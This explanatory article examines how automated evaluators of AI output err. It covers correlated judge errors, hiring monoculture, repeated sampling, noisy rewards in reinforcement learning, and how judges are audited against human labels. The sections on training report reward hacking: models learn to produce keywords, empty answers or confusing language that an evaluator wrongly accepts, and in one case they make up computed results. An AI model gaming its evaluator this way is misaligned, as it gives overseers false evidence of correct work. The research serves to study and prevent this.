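If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%, and it reaches 5% if the first model also makes every error the second makes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one reading method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but only slightly less false agreement (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, pairs from different families again had a lower correlation, but more false agreement (8.9% against 8.4%). Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest.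 A more accurate second judge may therefore help more than one from a different company.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than double the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. No method of voting could have scored above 94.8%, because no model gave the right answer to those 17. With so few problems the estimate is imprecise, and errors in the answer key could also cause every model to be marked wrong.

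Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal errors the judges share, so a team can't find these errors by looking for disagreement between its judges. Suppose three judges give an essay 69, 70 and 71. The essay may deserve 70, or it may deserve 60 and all three judges may be about ten marks too generous. The scores would be the same in both cases, so the team needs an outside reference to tell them apart. In OpRaise's essay study, the examiners' marks were needed to show that all three models pulled grades towards the middle.

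### When everyone uses the same evaluator

A related problem is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that if competing firms all use one algorithm to rank job applicants, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. When firms rank applicants separately, a good applicant whom one firm underrates may still do well at another, but firms that share a ranking all pass over the same person.

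Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenization for cases where the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They tested whether systems that share components cause more of it. Sharing training data reliably increased it, but results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

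Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, they would interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so some rejections may have been correct.

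The results changed when Kim and colleagues gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. With one shared model, the applicants who found jobs got firms they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did worst with one shared model, as the theory predicts. They did best when they used the latest model from each of several companies, even though those models had more errors in common than randomly chosen ones. The newer models were accurate enough to outweigh the loss of diversity. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses another hiring market mathematically and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other markets.

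However, total welfare may not show what happens to individuals. If several universities used the same judge and it underrated a student's unusual style, the student would get low marks at all of them, and transferring between them wouldn't help.

### When a shared error is the lesser problem

Replacing an automated evaluator with human graders would make the errors less alike but might make them more frequent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Arbuzov, each time one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Experts who scored business ideas for *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) also differed in how strict they were. In one of the three subject areas, their agreement was close to or below chance on four of the six qualities they scored.

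People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. That comparison favours people because the reference was the most common human label, so an error most people made wouldn't be counted.

Suppose human graders would get 10% of a million decisions wrong, or about 100,000, with each error independent of the others. The evaluator with a 5% chance of a false assumption would get 50,000 wrong on average, and each person would face a 5% chance of a wrong decision instead of 10%. If the total harm is the sum of the harm to each person, the evaluator is the better choice, and the correlation between its errors doesn't matter.

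Correlation between errors matters when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. For example, an appeals office that can handle 100,000 cases a year might cope with human graders' errors but be overwhelmed by a million cases. Correlation also matters when a second evaluator is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, or when a person who gets a wrong decision has nowhere else to apply.

However, a shared error can be much easier to repair. Australia, for example, cancelled every Robodebt debt that relied on averaging. While testing the 67 models, Chen found that the program that extracted their answers was misreading long responses. The resulting scores were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and by 26 points for one model. Chen corrected the program and regraded every stored answer without rerunning the models.

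A shared error does less harm the sooner someone finds it. If a check reveals the agency's false assumption after 10,000 decisions, the average number of wrong decisions falls from 50,000 to 500, and the agency knows which ones to reverse. It would still have to find the human graders' scattered errors one by one. Early detection gives the automated evaluator a large advantage over human graders, provided the agency has kept its records and can undo the harm.

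## What happens when verdicts are used to select or train

The evaluators discussed so far mostly judged work that they did not influence. But AI developers also use verdicts to choose which of a model's attempts to keep and which of its behaviors to strengthen in training. Both uses change the mix of work that people end up with, and false accepts can become far more common in that mix than you would expect from the evaluator's error rate.

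### Trying again until something passes

One way to get better answers from a language model is to let it attempt a task repeatedly and keep the first answer that an evaluator accepts. Suppose the evaluator accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. If the model gets a task right 20% of the time, 100 attempts will on average contain 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and the evaluator will accept eight of the wrong ones. So 20 of the 28 accepted answers, or 71%, are right. If the model gets a harder task right only 1% of the time, the evaluator will on average accept 10 right answers and 99 wrong ones in 1,000 attempts, so only 9% of the accepted answers are right.

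Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that more attempts cannot raise these percentages. Each attempt is a fresh draw, so an answer that passes on the fiftieth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer within N attempts as

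(a/s)·[1 − (1−s)^N]

Here a is the chance that a single attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt is accepted, which approaches 1 as N grows. The other factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. On the harder task, 100 attempts almost guarantee an accepted answer, but there is a 91% chance that it's wrong. With a single attempt, the evaluator would probably have rejected the answer, and the user would at least have known that the model had failed.

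When tasks vary in difficulty, more attempts make accepted answers less trustworthy. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 tasks if half were like the easier one above and half like the harder one.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a right answer accepted | Tasks with a wrong answer accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 90 | 54% |
| 2 | 181 | 162 | 53% |
| 5 | 308 | 314 | 50% |
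| Unlimited | 403 | 597 | 40% |

Easier tasks mostly get an accepted answer early, so later attempts go to harder ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is two attempts, and a limit of five does more harm than good.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests as the reference. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was set high enough, it was better not to use the model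 at all. The limit was less severe for some model families, whose false accepts increased slowly with more attempts.

False rejects do less damage here because the model can try again, but they matter when attempts are limited. Iyengar studied an agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt at each. Filtering its patches through a judge lowered that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again.

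Real attempts at the same problem are also more alike than independent draws. Llama-3-8B was right in 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 maths problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar's figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Asking more judges about each answer doesn't reliably solve the problem either. On another set of maths problems, MATH-500, Iyengar compared one judge's verdict with a majority of nine verdicts. The majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so selection barely improved. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts did help, by up to 4.8 percentage points.

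Iyengar therefore recommends using a small labelled sample of the work to choose the number of attempts and checks. Plans made this way came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

### How verdicts train a model

Selection can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a common method of training models to reason, a training program repeats four steps, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out:

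1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An evaluator gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and often divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

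If three of four answers pass, the training program makes the model more likely to produce answers like those three and less likely to produce answers like the fourth. If all four pass or all four fail, the program has no difference to learn from. The verdicts are its only information about which answers are right, so it reinforces a wrongly accepted answer just as it would a right one.

Youden's J shows how much the model can learn when errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an answer is right and not on anything else about it. A right answer then earns an average reward of q1, the evaluator's sensitivity. A wrong one earns 1−q0, where q0 is the specificity. The difference between them is

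q1 − (1−q0) = q1 + q0 − 1 = J

Subtracting the group's average removes whatever reward right and wrong answers have in common, which leaves the difference between their average rewards, J, as the learning signal. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, for example, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.4. J is then 0.5, half that of a perfect evaluator, and Rad and colleagues calculate that training needs about twice as many steps. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi note that the signal scales exactly with J only when the program subtracts the average. Also dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, so "twice" is approximate.

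Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the final result, provided J is above zero. When they added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy improved with a positive J and got worse with a negative one. But real training runs end before a slowed model catches up. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of these experiments, the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, so J alone doesn't determine the score even when errors are random.

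### Learning with 40% of rewards flipped

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how much random error a model can tolerate in its rewards. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and, for 40% of the questions, flipped the reward of every answer, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. J was only 0.2, but the correct rewards still outnumbered the flipped ones. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero, the model failed to learn.

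The result depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of questions flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues think Qwen withstood the flips because it had already learned to reason before this training, and even its wrong answers contained useful reasoning. In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen for using phrases typical of careful reasoning and never checked its answers. Accuracy reached 70.21%, then declined as the model's reasoning became so long that it ran out of space to answer.

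Some of the apparent learning in such studies may be memory. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that gains from noisy or even random rewards on the Qwen2.5 models don't carry over to other families such as Llama. According to Gupta and Joshi, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. A model that has already seen a benchmark's problems may improve on it even with very poor rewards, so Lv and colleagues' result is weak evidence about how well other models can learn from such rewards.

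Wrong answer keys may also do more damage than random flips. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a study re-examining claims that models learn almost as well from "100% incorrect" answer keys. Many of the supposedly wrong answers were right, and training on more carefully selected wrong answers reduced test accuracy by over 9%. Gupta and Joshi explain that these answers were the model's own mistakes, so the training rewarded errors the model already tended to make.

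### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of 58 studies concludes that the kind of mistake an evaluator makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors usually only slow training. A false accept that depends on some feature of the answer can be much worse, because the model can learn to produce that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals. A program can check the answers perfectly, so they could add one kind of error at a time to the rewards and still measure the models' true accuracy.

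| Error added to the evaluator | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rose more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalled below its normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | Stalled at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing the name of a programming language | Collapsed to 0.6% |

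With correct rewards, accuracy reached 85.6%. The keywords in the last two rows are harmless in themselves, and the evaluator makes the same mistake with both, so the difference must come from what the model does when it uses them. It can open politely and still work out the sum correctly. But when it used the name of the programming language, it tended to write a short program and, unable to run it, make up the result. The rewards reinforced this habit as well as the word.

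Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call conditional advantage, which compares the true accuracy of answers containing a trigger with that of the model's other answers. When a trigger was common from the start, accuracy collapsed if the answers containing it were worse than average and usually stalled if they were better. Once nearly every answer contained the trigger, nearly all of them earned a reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. Rare triggers in worse answers usually faded because the correct rewards still favoured other answers.

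The evaluator's error rate at the start of training can therefore be very misleading. Suppose that 5% of wrong answers initially contain the keyword that the evaluator wrongly accepts, and that it makes no other mistakes. Its specificity and J are both 0.95, so the theory of random errors predicts almost normal learning. If the model then learns to use the keyword every time, both fall to zero.

The evaluator that rejected English turned down nearly every right answer at first, so J was close to zero. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector, which let both models improve at arithmetic.

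Reducing an evaluator's false accepts can make the models trained on its verdicts less accurate. One evaluator accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range so that it accepted wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in one direction.

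Using a perfect evaluator in one step out of ten was enough to turn most stalled runs, a milder failure than collapse, into slow ones. Preventing a collapse took a perfect evaluator in every second step, and even then the model usually kept using the trigger, though it also reasoned correctly.

These errors were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi found similar results with real evaluators. In one study, where a judge provided the rewards, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, weak programming tests gave models credit for wrong programs, but those programs didn't become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate problems was unaffected. False accepts seem to be dangerous only if the model can produce the outputs that trigger them often enough for the rewards to reinforce those outputs.

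The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most used maths problems, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear how often, or how quickly, today's much larger models would find such errors. The survey found no training studies of agents working on long tasks.

### More accurate on fixed answers, worse in training

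Developers often choose an evaluator by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether that accuracy predicts how well the evaluator works in training. They compared rule sets and judges on 8,000 answers to maths problems, then used some of these evaluators to provide rewards.

On the fixed answers, the rule sets almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected an average of 14% of right ones, much as in other audits of answer checkers. Huang and colleagues therefore added a judge, at first a small, general-purpose reasoning model, to recheck the rejected answers. It recognized 49% of the right answers among them, and 68% of the answers it accepted were right. After they fine-tuned the judge by training it further on examples of the task, these figures rose to 62% and 73%.

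The order reversed in training. The table shows the best average score that Qwen2.5-7B reached on six maths benchmarks with each source of rewards. Its average before training was 41.0.

| Source of rewards | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Rule set alone | 55.0 |
| Rule set plus original judge | 57.3 |
| Rule set plus fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

These scores come from the best point in each run, so they don't show what happened later. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge, the rewards rose sharply while the model's true performance fell. The model had learned to give certain answers that had no mathematical content but that the judge accepted. Huang and colleagues could see this because GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human graders, regraded a sample of answers throughout training.

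The fixed answers couldn't have revealed this weakness, because they came from models trying to solve the problems, and such models rarely give empty or meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues later gave the judges meaningless answers, and even the original judge accepted many of them. They suspect the original judge caused no trouble in training only because the model being trained wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. So a smooth training run doesn't show that a judge is safe to use with a stronger model.

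But another fine-tuned judge, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, was both more accurate on the fixed answers and accepted almost none of the meaningless ones. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend using rules where rules work well and adding a judge of this kind elsewhere.

### Why an audit goes stale

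An evaluator's error rates can change even if nobody exploits its mistakes, because as the system being evaluated improves, it makes different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions from 12 benchmarks and judge one another's answers without an answer key. As the models writing the answers got stronger, the judges' sensitivity rose only slightly, but their specificity fell substantially. In the example Gupta and Joshi cite from this study, specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17. A strong model's wrong answer may contain a plausible argument with one bad step, which is harder to spot than the often obvious mistakes of a weak model.

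Suppose a developer audits a judge on a weak system and finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.68. The developer then uses it on a stronger system that is right 80% of the time. Based on the audit, the developer would expect about 92% of accepted answers to be right. But if specificity has fallen to 0.17 on the stronger system, only about 81% will be, barely better than accepting everything. The developer might not notice, because most accepted answers are still right.

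An audit's results can also stop being accurate when the questions change. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Zhou and colleagues, 49.0% of correct answers were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. A developer who audits a judge on easy questions could therefore greatly underestimate how often it will reject correct answers to hard ones.

Weak models can benefit from filtering when their mistakes are easy to spot. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma2 models, the gap between the smaller and the larger one shrank by 75.7%. How much filtering can improve a model depends on which of its mistakes the evaluator misses, so this result is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that some weaker models can never catch up.

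Test suites have a similar problem. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early, weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models have more false positives, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass.

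Both can be true because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each is much more likely to pass the tests. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

Rule sets mainly make more false rejects as the models they grade get stronger. Huang and colleagues found that a rule set accepted an average of only 92% of correct answers from stronger reasoning models, a much lower share than from weaker ones. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are often longer and can be written in more ways.

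These comparisons are all between different models, not between earlier and later versions of one model in training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured how much a changing model increases an evaluator's exploitable errors during training, although they expect audits on fixed answers to understate the problem. They recommend measuring an evaluator's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. Developers also need to recalibrate the evaluator for each new model.

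## What human judgement can establish about an evaluator

To count an evaluator's mistakes, someone has to decide what the right verdicts were. People usually do this, but they disagree with one another, change their minds and make mistakes. The result of an audit therefore depends on whose judgement serves as the reference and how the auditors measure agreement with it.

### Choosing the reference

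Suppose an AI system compares two brain scans and reports that a tumour hasn't grown, and a judge passes the report. One neuroradiologist agrees, but two others think the tumour has grown and call the report a serious error. Did the judge make a false accept?

If one expert supplies the reference, the result depends on which expert was available. Using one expert costs less than using several, but without a second opinion nobody can tell the evaluator's mistakes from the expert's.

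Most of the auditors judge the report wrong. Voting removes mistakes that only one person makes, but if the auditors record only the winning label, a close vote looks the same as a unanimous one. The majority may also be mistaken, perhaps because the second scan was taken at a different angle, which made the tumour look bigger.

Adjudication, in which the experts discuss the case or another expert reviews their reasons, could reveal this because the dissenter can point out the angle. But it takes longer, and the most senior person may win the argument even when wrong.

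A later outcome, such as a scan three months later, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the report. But the tumour might have started growing after the report, or treatment might have shrunk it, so the later scan may not show who was right about the earlier ones. Outcomes are also often missing for one kind of verdict. For example, an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

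The choice of expert as the reference sometimes makes little difference. For *BrainTRACE* (2026), a test of AI reasoning about brain scans, two neuroradiologists graded the same 60 reasoning steps without seeing each other's grades or the automated judge's. The published rates imply that one found critical errors in 31 steps and the other in 28, and that they disagreed about seven. The judge flagged only 15 steps, all of which both experts had also flagged. With either expert as the reference, it therefore passed every step without a critical error (100% sensitivity) and caught about half of the steps with one (48% or 54% specificity). The paper swaps these two terms because it treats finding an error as the positive result. The judge missed 11 of the 26 errors that both experts found, so disagreement between the experts doesn't fully explain its leniency. The rates are rough because the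 steps came from only ten patients' cases.

### Why raw agreement misleads

An evaluator's rate of agreement with human ratings can hide large differences in usefulness. Suppose people have rated 900 pieces of work as good and 100 as poor. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. A second judge accepts 95% of the good work and rejects half of the poor work, which makes it far more useful. But it agrees with the human ratings on 855 good pieces and 50 poor ones, or only 90.5% of the total.

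Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge kept the same numbers of acceptances and rejections but assigned them at random. This expected agreement equals the share of work that people call good times the share that the judge accepts, plus the share that people call poor times the share that the judge rejects. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

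For the judge that accepts everything, pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Its observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The second judge accepts 905 pieces and rejects 95, so its pₑ is 0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.095 = 0.824, and

κ = (0.905 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) ≈ 0.46

Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the mix of work even when a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows this for the second judge on three pools of 1,000 pieces.

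| Good and poor work | Raw agreement | Kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 900 and 100 | 90.5% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 990 and 10 | 94.6% | 0.14 | 0.45 |

In the last pool, raw agreement is highest and kappa is lowest, although the judge hasn't changed. A low kappa can therefore occur because nearly all the work was good. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), people checked descriptions written by a language model, and the kappa between them was only 0.194, largely because they passed almost everything. An audit should report sensitivity, specificity and the mix of good and bad work alongside kappa.

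A single kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A majority vote of three judges had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but the kappas for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. The overall figure would badly mislead a clinic that cared most about the weakest criterion.

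Agreement on how systems rank can hide disagreement about individual items. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites research on conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked whole systems exactly as people did, while agreement on individual items was as low as 0.12. Such measures may be good enough for choosing a system, but not for deciding whether one answer is acceptable.

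### What 21 judges scored on three benchmarks

In the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, where human experts chose the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, where judges must tell a preferred answer from a rejected one. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

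Chance explains only part of the gap between the 85% agreement reported for MT-Bench and the kappa of about 0.48 that Norman and colleagues say it corresponds to. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% agreement should give a kappa of 0.78. But the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa appears to include them. A kappa of 0.48 implies that the judge agreed with people on about 65% of all the pairs, so the 85% overstates how often they agree. Roughly half of the gap comes from dropping the ties and half from correcting for chance.

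The judges' rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement means little, because the 21 judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's 0.28 shows a real weakness at recognizing correct answers. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark.

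Qwen 3 8B was one of the two judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased by answer order. Its test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992, but swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks before anyone puts a judge to use:

1. Report kappa, or another measure that corrects for chance, and treat it as the main result.
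2. Show the judge each pair in both orders, and report how far its preference for one position departs from 50%.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with its randomness setting at zero and without reusing stored replies.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that the departure in step 2 is below 10 percentage points before calling the judge reliable.

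These checks take little effort and would have caught Qwen 3 8B. But a judge that picks the first answer 59% of the time would pass them, and they don't separate false accepts from false rejects. A team could also complete them all on public benchmarks without labelling any of its own work. Llama's fall from fifth to 20th suggests that relying on public benchmarks alone would be a mistake.

### Using human disagreement as the yardstick

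In a sample of MT-Bench items that several experts had labelled, the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, so a kappa of 0.48 may be no worse than people achieve. Most of the 21 judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Several studies use agreement between people as the standard. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on work where the average kappa between two people was 0.80. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in or above the human range. A constant error, such as marking everything one point too high, lowers kappa but not correlation. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agreement between judges and a panel of five experts was within the range found between pairs of those experts on all three qualities scored.

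Agreement between automated judges is a poor substitute for comparing them with people. *SciIntBench* (2026) had two judges assess whether AI models respected the rules of research integrity. The judges had a kappa of 0.94 with each other, but each had a kappa of only 0.86 or 0.87 with the majority of three people. The judges agreed with the people as well as the people agreed among themselves, but a team that looked only at the 0.94 would have overestimated the judges' accuracy.

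Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, meaning a person who labels the items. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. Set one person aside. On each item, compare how well that person's label and the judge's label match the labels of the remaining people.
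3. Find the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly larger than what is left.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct for having run several tests.
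6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose teachers mark 100 short answers, and one teacher is compared with the judge on how well each matches the other teachers. The two match equally well on 70 answers, the teacher does better on 18, and the judge does better on 12. The teacher therefore does at least as well as the judge on 88% of answers, and the judge does at least as well as the teacher on 82%. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the people are experts, which lowers the teacher's share to 68%. The judge then wins by 14 points, with a standard error of about 5.5. With the ε of 0.1 that they recommend for crowd workers, the judge is only 4 points ahead, which is not significant.

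A judge can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and it gets the largest allowance when those people are experts. That may be reasonable if expert time is scarce and mistakes do little harm, but a hospital might want to set the allowance, ε, to zero.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with the right prompt, but results varied even within a single task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with shape features, such as irregular borders.

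The test needs the same people to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a successor that removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks a few human labels for each, and swaps one of them for the judge's. The judge passes if the swap doesn't increase disagreement by more than about 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall no lower than 0.56. Of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, 71 passed. The number rose to 95 when each judge used the best of five prompts, but this also gave each judge five chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that people barely share a standard that a judge could match.

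Neither test measures accuracy directly. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label, or the average for numerical ratings. In the brain scan example, a judge that noticed the change of angle would score lower than one that made the same mistake as the majority.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

People can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. "As I explained in my last email" might be polite or curt, and a rater who finds both readings reasonable still has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that it can make auditors choose the wrong judge.

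Suppose a company has 100 replies to customers. For 70 of them, "polite" is the only reasonable rating. For the other 30, people find both "polite" and "curt" reasonable, but choose "polite" when they can give only one rating. One automated judge rates those 30 "curt" and the rest "polite", so it agrees with people on 70% of the replies. Another rates every reply "polite" regardless of content, and agrees on 100%. If the company audited the judges against single ratings, it would choose the second. But if it wants to rewrite any reply that a customer could reasonably find curt, only the first judge identifies those replies.

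Collecting more single ratings wouldn't fix this, because the raters would keep resolving the borderline cases the same way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single ratings can't reveal which ratings people find reasonable unless the task is fully specified, meaning that raters never have to choose between ratings they consider equally good. They recommend asking raters to select every rating they find reasonable, then comparing the judge with those sets. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen using standard audits performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using this method.

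The measure of agreement can also change which evaluator is chosen. In a case study on toxic online comments, one measure would have led to choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another to choosing Mistral Small. When Guerdan and colleagues assumed that people's single ratings reflected their full views, Claude scored 0.61 for making the same filtering decisions as people, and Mistral Small scored 0.06.

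Accepting any reasonable rating as correct creates a new decision for the auditors, because a judge that always picks the most generous one will never be wrong. The company still has to decide what share of people must find a borderline reply curt before it needs rewriting.

### Criteria that change during grading

Even one person's standard may change during an audit. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use an experimental tool for building evaluators. The professionals graded a language model's attempts to list the people, companies and other things named in tweets, while the tool generated checks and compared them with the grades.

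Some participants had a rule that every item on a list must be a proper noun. Two of them at first gave a bad grade to any output that broke the rule, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several participants also wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of mistake, but the tool wouldn't let them without starting a new round. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades.

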